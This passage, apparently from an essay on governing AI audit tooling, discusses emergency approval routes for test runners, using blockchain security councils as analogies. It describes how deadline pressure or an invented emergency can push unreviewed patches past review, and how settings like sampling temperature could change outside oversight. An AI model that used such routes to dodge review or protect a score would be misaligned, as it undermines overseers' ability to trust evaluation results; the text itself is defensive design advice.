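An allowlist that contained only fully approved entries would put an auditor in the same position. The auditor could keep using a fully approved runner with a known hole, or switch to a safer one whose results the regulator might not accept. The short-lived emergency entry in the fifth step avoids this if the regulator agrees in advance to accept results from it and labels them as depending on a later review. If that review finds a fault, the regulator knows which results to reopen.

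### When the emergency route becomes the usual one

On Arbitrum, the emergency route is about 17 times as fast as the ordinary one, even with a day for checking. In the audit example, a runner that faced a 15-day review queue and then a wait of about eight days could go into use the same afternoon if somebody called it urgent. An auditor with three days left and a grader that rejects "12.0" will be tempted to call a fix urgent. That fault puts only the score at risk, so it should never qualify as an emergency, and the rules have to exclude it before the deadline approaches.

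An attacker can also invent an emergency. L2BEAT warns that time pressure makes signers less able to examine a proposal, and that an attacker could create that pressure to get a malicious change approved. Stopping the audit is a good defence here too, because nobody then has to sign anything immediately, and a message insisting that they must is a reason for suspicion.

The regulator can watch for abuse in the approval records:

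- *How often.* If genuine emergencies arrive at random and average two a year, the chance of six or more in a year is about 1.7%. Six would justify questions.
- *What the patch repairs.* Every emergency entry should name a fault that existed in the earlier version, and a reviewer should be able to reproduce it there.
- *How large it is.* A patch of 1,500 lines is an ordinary update in a hurry.
- *When it arrives.* Emergencies that cluster in the last days before a release or a deadline need an explanation.
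- *What the later review finds.* Unrelated changes in an emergency patch are a bad sign even when they are harmless.

The count alone could be misleading in a month like November 2026, which had 200 vulnerabilities, so the regulator should compare it with the public advisories. The regulator should also look at any party that has had no emergencies in three years, since that party may be leaving flaws unpatched to avoid the paperwork.

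Limits enforced by the key service are better than monitoring. The service can refuse any emergency entry valid for more than ten days, and refuse a second one for the same runner until a full approval has followed the first. Without the second limit, the parties could replace one unreviewed patch with another every ten days and never complete a review.

They also need to watch for changes that avoid both routes. The security council of Scroll, a layer 2 network, checked upgrades carefully. It often found mistakes in the guides the company prepared for it, and once found a wrongly set permission. But the company kept control of some operating settings. According to L2BEAT, over six days it raised two that determine fees, and users overpaid heavily. The council was formally responsible for protecting users but had neither the task nor the tools to monitor those settings. An audit's time limits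 and sampling temperature could change without review in the same way if they stay outside the measured code.

Scroll's company later abolished the council by its own decision. L2BEAT thinks the usual seven-day delay was too short for a change that gave the company sole power over upgrades, and would have preferred at least 30 days. An audit policy should likewise put any change to its emergency powers through its slowest approval process, with all three signatures and a full waiting period, because anyone who can rewrite those powers can classify any update as an emergency.
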